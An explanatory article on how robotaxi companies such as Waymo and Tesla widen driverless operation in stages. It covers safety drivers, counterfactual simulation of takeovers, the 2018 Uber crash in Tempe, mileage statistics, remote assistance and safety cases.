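# How robotaxis moved from safety drivers to driverless service, and how permission was widened and withdrawn

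## The steps from a safety driver to open service

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. A rider orders one through an app, and an automated driving system drives them to their destination without a person supervising. The system consists of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), computers, and the programs that turn sensor readings into steering and braking. Companies started with an employee behind the wheel, then removed people and restrictions in stages. At every stage, somebody had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to continue.

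Robotaxis are a different kind of product from cars with driver assistance, though the two can look similar from the outside. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human remains the driver and watches the road the whole time. At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi, the system does all the driving under set conditions and handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to step in.

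### The companies in December 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is by far the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Counts of the places it serves range from 13 to 15, presumably because people draw the boundaries differently. It offered freeway rides in five of those places until November, when it paused all freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

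Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, no longer runs a robotaxi service. It lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the work in December 2024.

Tesla started later than Waymo and is much smaller. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported one million unsupervised miles for Tesla, compared with a total of more than 200 million miles for Waymo. At the start of November 2026, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, where Tesla's cars carried riders with no safety monitor on board. 闫 (2026), in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, counted eight by including California, where an employee presumably still sits at the wheel. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a service is running without monitors. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi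 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could say only that the Austin cars seemed to be.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals. The main Chinese operators are Baidu (Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide, which run driverless fleets in Chinese cities and have taken their cars to the Gulf states.

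### Where a car may drive

The "set conditions" of Level 4, called the operational design domain, are the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather for which engineers designed the system. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, describes one in full. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog. Two maps, one of Northern and one of Southern California, show its boundaries. The domain excludes widespread snow or ice on the road.

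The approved domain is an outer limit, and the actual service is usually smaller. Waymo reserves the right to further restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. San Diego was inside the approved maps from November 2025, but Waymo didn't take its first public riders there until September 2026.

### The seven steps

Companies use different names (Waymo calls its safety drivers "autonomous specialists" and its driverless trips "rider-only"), but the steps usually come in this order.

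1. Mapping and manual driving. Employees drive the cars by hand through a new city while the sensors record it. Waymo (2023) describes small fleets, closed to the public. Every ordinary protection is still in place, and people nearby face the risk of one more car with a person driving it.

2. Driving with a safety driver. The automated system now drives, and a safety driver, a trained employee at the wheel, watches it and takes over when needed. A takeover, or a moment when the system hands back control, is a disengagement. What has gone is a person's continuous control of the car. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, stress that these employees do not steer or plan a route; they monitor, so they have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. They share the risk with everyone else on the street.

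3. Driverless cars without passengers. Driverless operation means driving with nobody in the car, or only passengers, so that no one on board is expected to take over. This step removes the safety driver, and it is the largest single loss of protection on the list. As the cabin is empty, all of the risk falls on people outside it: pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, none of whom agreed to take part.

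4. Employees as riders. A crash can now injure someone inside, and riders create situations that an empty car never meets, such as a door opening into traffic. The people exposed are staff, who know roughly what they are getting into and can report problems straight to the engineers. In Denver in August 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), dozens of Waymo cars had been shuttling employees around for more than a month, and the company still had no exact date for the public.

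5. Invited riders. Members of the public who signed up get access in batches. Inside knowledge no longer protects the rider, but the company still decides how many people ride and where. Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in Dallas* (2026) describes invitations in phases and a service confined at first to a handful of neighbourhoods. "Invited" need not mean few: Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas interest list before it opened the service to all.

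6. The paying public. Anyone with the app can ride, including tourists and people who have never given the technology a thought. The company gives up choosing its passengers. More riders also mean more cars, so everybody else on those streets meets them more often.

7. More area, hours, weather and road types. Here the company gives up easy conditions. In 2019 and 2020 Waymo's driverless cars near Phoenix kept to roads with limits of 45 miles per hour or less and did not run in heavy rain or dust storms, as Schwall and colleagues record. By October 2026 the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The newly exposed are people in streets that had no robotaxis before and, on freeways, people travelling at speeds where a mistake does far more damage.

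In practice, these steps can overlap or happen out of order. When Waymo prepared to enter downtown Phoenix, it planned to let employees hail rides while safety drivers were still at the wheel (Waymo, 2022), so step 4 would begin during step 2. In its 2026 launches, employees rode from the start of driverless operation, so steps 3 and 4 happened at the same time. Axios reported at the Dallas launch that fares would be comparable to Uber's and Lyft's, so invited riders can also be paying riders.

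Companies return to an earlier step when they add a new kind of road or a new vehicle, even in a city where the service is already open. For Phoenix freeways, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) set out the same order: safety drivers first, then driverless trips for employees, then ordinary riders. In July 2026, Waymo had safety drivers in its new Hyundai cars, although it was already running driverless service in more than ten cities.

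Steps 3 to 6 differ in how much the people inside the car know and whether they volunteered. For pedestrians, only the number of cars changes between step 3 and step 6.

### What replaces the person at the wheel

Remote assistance is one of two arrangements that take over part of the safety driver's job. Staff at a distance advise a driverless car or respond to its requests for information while the car still does the driving. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, explain how this works at Waymo. When the software detects something unexpected, it contacts the remote staff, who can confirm what the sensors have picked up and add context. They can also direct the car to pull over, for example because of a road closure far ahead, but they cannot steer it. By design, the car does not depend on them for anything safety-critical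 or urgent, so remote assistance can help a stuck car but cannot prevent an imminent collision.

The other is the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driverless car tries to reach after a fault or a crash. To get there, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over if it can and stopping. It should do the same when it leaves its operational design domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, treats such exits as inevitable on open roads, however hard engineers try to prevent them, because conditions change after the trip has begun.

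Stopping is a sensible default, but it may not be the safest option. A stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, and the Cruise car of October 2023 dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. Waymo's reviewers also treat stops as a source of risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) includes target rates for improper stops and strandings among the company's release criteria, with separate attention to places near high-speed routes.

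### Three kinds of gate

A gate is a point at which operation may widen only if a company has produced specified evidence and someone with authority has accepted it. Gates are less clear-cut in practice. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies, none based in the United States, and found no universal pass mark. One interviewee described staggered release phases with mileage targets, while another stressed how hard it is to say how much road data is enough. Decisions depended on the engineers' experience as well as on requirements and measurements.

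The company must first decide for itself that the system is ready. Waymo calls this a readiness determination, a formal decision that a given software version and vehicle may operate in a given way in a given place. According to Webb and colleagues, new software, a major hardware change, the removal of the safety driver and any significant widening of the domain each require one. The test is the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard that most companies and regulators use and that allows for some remaining risk. The company may support its decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

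Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo's reviewers apply, from cybersecurity to behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo (2025) said this was more detail than any other company in the field had published. The list gives no pass marks, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what score would have stopped a launch.

California requires far more of robotaxi companies than many other states do. A deployment permit there lets a company offer its cars to the public outside a testing programme, and two agencies regulate the service. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025. Before Waymo could carry paying riders across it, the Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid passenger transport, had to accept a new passenger safety plan. Waymo requested that approval in January 2026.

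Monitoring after launch differs from the earlier steps because the public is already exposed. Its findings can lead to limits on, or an end to, an operation that both the company and the regulator have approved. At Waymo, engineers on call day and night can restrict all or part of the fleet. Over longer periods, analysts compare the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads, known as the human benchmark. Favarò and colleagues regard this as a necessary second part of the company's decision, because a forecast made before launch needs to be confirmed by real driving in the specific domain.

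Waymo had judged its cars ready for California's freeways, and its approved domain included them at every speed limit. But after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on November 11, 2026, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, but days later Waymo voluntarily took its cars off the freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

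## What driving with a safety driver can and cannot prove

A company gathers most of its early road evidence while a safety driver can still take over. This protects the public, but when the driver does take over, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. The crash record therefore shows how the car and driver perform together, while the company wants to know how the car would perform alone.

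### Reconstructing what the car would have done

When a safety driver takes over, Waymo uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened in the next few seconds without the human. Schwall and colleagues describe how engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the sensor recordings, and then run the same version of the driving software that was on the car that day. The engineers compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of nearby road users. If the simulated car never occupies the same spot as another road user at the same time, they record no contact.

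If the simulated car overlaps a recorded one, that doesn't necessarily mean they would have crashed, because the recorded driver was reacting to what the safety driver did. Suppose a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, which leaves out the takeover, the Waymo keeps slowing and the recorded car drives through it, though its driver would probably have braked if the Waymo had really slowed down.

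For these cases, the engineers replace the recorded driver with a model of how humans avoid collisions, which has a reaction time and limits on how hard it can brake or swerve. If the vehicles still touch, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the impact speed, the angle and the kind of object hit. More than 99.9% of takeovers lead to no contact in simulation.

The model gives one fixed reaction to a given situation, but people vary. A distracted driver might have hit a car that the simulated driver avoided, and an alert one might have avoided a simulated crash. The simulation also stops at the first impact, so it leaves out any second collision. The behaviour models are proprietary to Waymo, so outsiders largely have to trust its count of simulated contacts. Still, the engineers have to simulate only the few seconds after the takeover, because the software was driving in real traffic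 until then.

### Waymo's record from 2019 and 2020

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. They added 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts, and simulating the takeovers produced another 27. In two of the actual contacts, the safety driver had made the impact less severe, so they counted the worse simulated outcome instead. The published total is therefore 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

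The threshold for a contact was very low, so a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car counted. The events were sorted by severity on a scale from the car-industry standard ISO 26262, which runs from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries).

- Thirty contacts were S0.
- Seventeen were S1, which means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. In eight of these, an airbag went off in one of the vehicles or would have done.
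- None were S2 or S3.

Thirteen of the 17 S1 contacts happened only in simulation, so a log of actual crashes would have left out most of the more serious events. The worst was a simulated collision with an oncoming driver who turned left across the Waymo's path. The Waymo slowed by only 12 mph before impact, and the collision's severity came close to S2.

By Waymo's classification, another road user broke a rule or drove badly in nearly all of the 47 events, including all eight involving airbag deployment. In 15 of the 16 rear-end collisions, someone else ran into the Waymo. No Waymo left the road or hit a fixed object, even in simulation. Such crashes, together with rollovers, make up 27% of fatal collisions on comparable US roads, so this record is decent evidence of basic competence.

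In four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time. The repetition suggests that something about the way the car made these turns, rather than bad luck, led other drivers to make this mistake. Supervised driving is good for finding patterns like this, because they recur often enough for engineers to notice and fix them.

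According to the paper, 6.1 million miles are enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of S0 and S1 events, but far too few to show much about S2 and S3 events. The paper also warns against comparing its 47 contacts with police statistics, because people don't report most minor bumps to the police.

### Why takeover counts mislead

For years, California required companies to file annual reports of their disengagements during testing. Outsiders used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, which was easy to compare but a poor measure of safety.

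A company chooses where it tests, and quiet suburban streets produce fewer takeovers than a busy downtown. It also decides when its safety drivers should step in. If it tells them to take over at the first hint of trouble, it will report more disengagements and put fewer people at risk. If it tells them to wait and see, its numbers improve while its testing gets more dangerous. Even the definition varies. Schwall and colleagues count every end to automated driving, while California's rules covered only certain safety-relevant ones. The reports also left out the most mature services, since companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*. (DMV stands for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

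The California DMV eventually gave up on deactivation reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, officials complained of "intensive overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on April 28. Companies must now report collisions, miles travelled, cars that get stuck, traffic violations and system failures that affect the driving, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. The exact list depends on the permit. Under the draft described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, companies would report system failures monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment.

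These events are closer to actual harm than takeovers in general are. But which events count depends on how companies interpret the word "failure". A car can misjudge a scene badly while every part of it works as designed, and if the safety driver takes over in time, a company might not consider that a system failure. In the best-known crash of a supervised test car, the car made this kind of error and the safety driver did not prevent the crash.

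### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path from scratch. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for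 pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, with no warning to the safety driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

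This design left everything to the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so the crash technically counted as a disengagement. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

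The agency named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with that braking switched on, the car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

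The safety driver had covered the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance a few months before, so one employee's carelessness doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The NTSB points to research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. People get worse at noticing a machine's mistakes as it becomes more reliable, so a safety driver may become less dependable as the system improves and the company gets closer to removing the driver.

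Companies can partly counteract safety drivers' inattention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Waymo continually monitors its safety drivers for drowsiness, according to Schwall and colleagues. These checks matter for the data as well as for safety, because if an inattentive driver misses a dangerous moment that happens to end well, engineers have no takeover to simulate.

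Before the crash, Uber's cars had travelled this route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. If every trip was a complete loop, they had covered about 560,000 miles there without killing anyone, which is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of event, such as a death. The true rate of deaths could be zero, or the fleet could have been lucky. To find out how lucky, statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a particular number of events when they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per mile, the expected number of events in *n* miles is λ*n*, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is:

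P(*k*) = e^(−λ*n*) × (λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!

For no events at all, *k* is 0 and the formula shrinks to:

P(0) = e^(−λ*n*)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual cut-off for "too unlikely" is 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the clean run is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ*n* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if cars drive *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of runs of that length would include at least one event. The true rate may be far below the bound.

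For Uber's loop, 3 divided by 560,000 gives a ceiling of about 540 deaths per 100 million miles. The average for US roads in 2013 was 1.09. Uber's clean record on the loop was therefore compatible with the system and its safety driver together being almost 500 times as deadly as human drivers.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, turned the question around for RAND, a US research institute. How far would a fleet have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers? They treated every mile as a separate trial, but with events this rare the answer is the same as with the Poisson formula:

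*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Companies usually have far less evidence before a launch. California's new rules require at least 50,000 test miles. If nobody gets hurt in that distance, the ceiling is 3/50,000, or 60 injuries per million miles. Waymo had driven 74,000 driverless miles by September 2020, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which lowers the ceiling to about 40 per million. The lower ceiling applies only to serious injuries, because there had been one driverless crash, in which another car rear-ended the Waymo. For crashes of any kind, one event raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, so the ceiling is about 64 per million miles.

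Human drivers' rate of injury crashes is far below either ceiling. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. This is a count of injured people, and one crash can injure several, so the rate of injury crashes must be lower still. The ceilings of 60 and 40 are therefore at least 78 and 52 times the human rate of reported injury crashes. Including unreported injuries would raise the human figure to roughly one per million miles, and the rate on city streets is probably higher than the national average, but neither adjustment would bring the human rate close to either ceiling.

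A 50,000-mile test can expose a terrible system, but completing it without an injury doesn't show whether a system is good or mediocre. At the average US injury rate, a human driver has about a 96% chance of completing the test without an injury, and a driver ten times as dangerous still has a 68% chance.

Even 270 million miles, a distance comparable to everything Waymo has driven without a driver, would be weak evidence about a fleet's death rate. At the average human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about three (270 × 1.09/100 = 2.9). By chance, most runs of that length would have between one and five deaths, and about one in 20 would have none. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would still have three or more deaths almost a fifth of the time.

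### Which harms mileage can test before launch

It is also unrealistic to expect a fleet to avoid all the smaller harms, because somebody will eventually bump into a robotaxi however well it drives. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated the distances for a fleet that does have crashes, using human drivers' rates as the benchmark.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
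|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a run with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A larger safety advantage takes fewer miles to prove. By the same formula, a fleet with half the injury and death rates of human drivers would need about 16 million miles to show the difference in injuries and 1.1 billion miles to show it in deaths.

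Supervised testing can thus measure the rates of minor contacts and ordinary crashes. A company that can drive tens of millions of supervised miles can also learn something useful about injuries, if it trusts its simulations of the takeovers. Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles had no S2 or S3 contact, actual or simulated, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such contacts at about 0.5 per million miles. That limit is still 45 times the human death rate, and no company could realistically test for deaths in this way before it launches.

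RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of these cars are on the road. Until then, decisions about the most serious harm have to rest on other evidence. Schwall and colleagues suggest that minor collisions can help, since their angle and circumstances may show how a serious one could happen. Waymo also relies on simulation and on staged emergencies on closed courses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten ways to reduce the distance that companies have to drive. Several looked promising, but all had substantial gaps or weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing.

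### Why a software update weakens old miles

All of these calculations assume that the rate stays constant. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list discussion in which the researcher Lorenzo Strigini explained that the inference holds only if the system and the way it is used stay the same, including the surroundings and the pattern of driving. Miles on Phoenix streets with limits of 45 mph or less are therefore weak evidence about freeways, even with identical software.

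An update changes the system. The new version may be better on average but worse in some rare situation, and engineers can't use the earlier miles to find this out because the new version didn't drive them. Strictly speaking, *n* goes back to zero. Betschinske and colleagues apply the same logic to a failed test. If the hazard is serious enough, the engineers have to modify the system and start a new test. They can't extend the old test until it passes, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

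This rule is hard to meet for a product that changes often. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month, so with monthly updates, no version would reach the 3.9 million injury-free miles in the table.

In practice, companies don't discard the miles driven before a change, and it would be silly to do so after a small one. If engineers have altered only how the car behaves in car parks, its record at traffic lights is probably still relevant. How relevant is a matter of judgement and can't be calculated with the rule of three.

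Engineers can also run the new software through recordings of old drives, which is much faster than driving the miles again. But they may already have used those recordings to improve the software, so a good result could be misleading. Schwall and colleagues avoided testing a newer version on the 2019 takeovers for this reason. The other road users in a recording were also reacting to how the car drove that day, so the more differently the new version drives, the more of their behaviour the engineers have to make up.

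## How a company decides to remove the driver

A company can't tell from test miles alone whether a car is ready, so it also has to weigh simulations, hardware tests and its engineers' judgement. In 2020 Waymo published an outline of how it does this, followed by a fuller account in 2025.

Waymo makes a new readiness determination for every major change and examines the removal of the safety driver in the most detail. Approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit doesn't cover the same car on faster roads.

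*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* divides the evidence into hardware, behaviour and operations layers. The hardware layer is the easiest to test, because engineers can specify exactly what a brake or sensor must do and measure whether it does it. The behaviour layer is the driving software, which faces more situations than anyone could list. Engineers look for hazards while they design it, test it in thousands of scenarios, and estimate how it would have performed alone where they want to launch it. The operations layer consists of the people and procedures that support the cars, including remote staff, maintenance and emergency planning.

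### Backups for the brakes, steering and computer

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, they can still turn the wheel by hand. Waymo's cars have a second set of actuators, the devices that work the brakes and steering, because the company considers single systems too unreliable for driverless use. The cars also have backup power systems and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

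A second system helps much less if the same fault can disable both. Suppose one braking system fails on one trip in a million. Two independent systems would both fail on one trip in a trillion. But if they share a cable that breaks on one trip in ten million, the car will lose its brakes about that often, so adding the second system makes brake failure only about ten times less likely.

The car also has to detect the fault and decide whether to continue, pull off the road or stop where it is. After a minor loss of performance, a Waymo car can drive to a side street and park. After a total failure, its low-level computers apply the brakes wherever the car is, even in a fast lane.

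### What remote staff may do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest staffing figures, from February 2026. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The overseas staff became controversial after a Waymo executive's Senate testimony went viral (Hawkins, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, 2026).

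One agent can serve so many cars because no agent watches a particular car. Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated February 17, 2026, that a car sends a question to a pool of agents and usually gets an answer within seconds. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before an agent answers.

Some requests to Waymo's remote agents are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. For others, an agent suggests a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject. A specialised team in the United States deals with crashes, the police and towing. Agents cannot drive the cars, but if one has stopped in a lane on a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*,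 by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

The senator's office criticised Waymo for the longer delay on connections to the Philippines, where the median is 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for the American centres. At 65 mph, a car travels about 24 feet in 250 milliseconds and 14 feet in 150. But the agent also has to read the question and answer it, and the car travels nearly 290 feet in three seconds, so even a nearby agent would be too slow to prevent a freeway collision.

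A wrong answer from a remote agent is a more serious problem than a slow one. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car's software can probably reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but it is harder to reject a wrong answer when the software requested help with something it could not resolve.

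All seven companies that the senator asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system drives, and that requests per mile have fallen. That may be true, but without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how often agents' answers change what a car does, or how many chances there are for a mistake like the one with the school bus.

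Remote assistance can also run short when many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for remote confirmation. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission that requests far exceeded the usual volume from about 5 p.m., so responses took longer and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

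Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests from its cars and a way to notify the cars that an area has lost power, so that they send requests less often. A readiness review has to allow for such surges, because staffing that is ample on a normal day can be inadequate when hundreds of cars send the same request.

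### The twelve criteria, applied to freeways

The hypothetical examples here show how the twelve criteria in Favarò and colleagues would apply to a company that already runs driverless cars on city streets and wants to add freeways.

1. System safety. Engineers list what could go wrong with the hardware, the driving and the running of the service. They estimate how likely each cause is and how bad the worst plausible result would be. A fault that makes the car stop dead is a nuisance on a side street but could kill someone on a freeway, so they have to rate it again.

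2. Cybersecurity. Reviewers consider how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do. Higher speeds increase the harm even if the attack gets no easier.

3. Verification and validation. Experts write requirements and attach a measurable test to each. At freeway speeds, a car needs to see further ahead than it does at 25 mph, so engineers check whether the existing sensors reach far enough.

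4. Collision avoidance. In simulation, another road user does something dangerous, such as cutting in and braking. Engineers compare the car's response with that of a reference driver, such as a model of a sober person who is watching the road.

5. Predicted crash rate. Analysts use real and simulated crashes to predict the rate at each level of severity, then compare it with a human benchmark. The benchmark for city streets won't do here, because freeway crashes are different.

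6. Impeded progress. Reviewers predict how often cars will stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded until someone retrieves them. A rate that is tolerable in the city may be too high for a freeway.

7. Rules of the road. Staff turn traffic laws into requirements that they can test. The car now has to obey freeway lane closures and make room for stopped emergency vehicles.

8. Vulnerable road users. Reviewers collect the notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other tests. Freeways have few pedestrians, but a person who has just climbed out of a broken-down car is in great danger.

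9. High-severity situations. Engineers list the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries and test the car in them. They also track how often they discover new ones. If every week of freeway testing adds several, the list is nowhere near complete.

10. Conservative severity estimates. Engineers rate a software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused. A careless lane change counts as serious even if the next lane happened to be empty.

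11. Risk management. Engineers compare what the car should do with what it does. If a risk is still above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it, they escalate it, and it needs a resolution by a set deadline.

12. Field safety. A monitoring team looks for new dangers in daily operation and can suspend all or part of the service.

Several of these criteria, including the first, third and last two, partly test whether employees have done their work properly. A company could complete every analysis on its list and still miss a hazard, so doing well on these criteria is weaker evidence of safety than doing well on the driving itself.

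### Who approves a launch, and on what terms

A specialist owns each method, recommends targets for it and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. Waymo's Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, so nobody should be able to lower them after seeing the results.

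No formula combines the twelve results. If the imaginary freeway car avoids collisions well but gets stranded too often, the board has to judge how much that matters. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion formally outranks the others, though a single event can block a launch or restrict an existing service, and both have happened at Waymo. Separate reviews check whether the company can support the new service. For freeways, this might include getting a tow truck to a stranded car quickly.

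Approval usually comes with conditions. The board can exclude difficult weather, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage and set each city's share of that mileage. For example, it might allow freeway driving only in dry weather and with employees on board.

A mileage cap limits the expected harm when the forecast is uncertain. If analysts expect between 0.02 and 0.2 serious injuries per million freeway miles, and the board caps the first phase at 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious injuries is at most 0.1. But if nobody is seriously hurt in that phase, the rule of three excludes only rates above 6 per million, which is 30 times the pessimistic forecast. The first phase can reveal a large error in the forecast, but it can't confirm that the forecast was right.

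### Building a safety case

A safety case consists of claims about safety, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. The company needs the argument because good test results alone don't show why those tests were the right ones.

A company might claim, for example, that a car can lose its main computer on a freeway without creating an unreasonable risk. It could argue that the failure is dangerous only if the backup doesn't take over, can't control the car, or stops it somewhere other drivers will hit it. The company then has to support a smaller claim about each possibility.

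| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The backup takes over in time | Engineers cut off the main computer in hundreds of bench tests | A computer that gives wrong answers may be harder to detect than a dead one |
| The backup can steer and brake at 65 mph | Trials on a closed course | The track was dry |
| The car stops out of traffic | Simulated stops along the planned routes | Some stretches have no shoulder |

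The third weakness undermines the main claim. The company can respond by collecting more evidence, changing the car, or narrowing the claim by keeping the car off stretches of road without a shoulder. A safety case can therefore lead to a smaller operational design domain.

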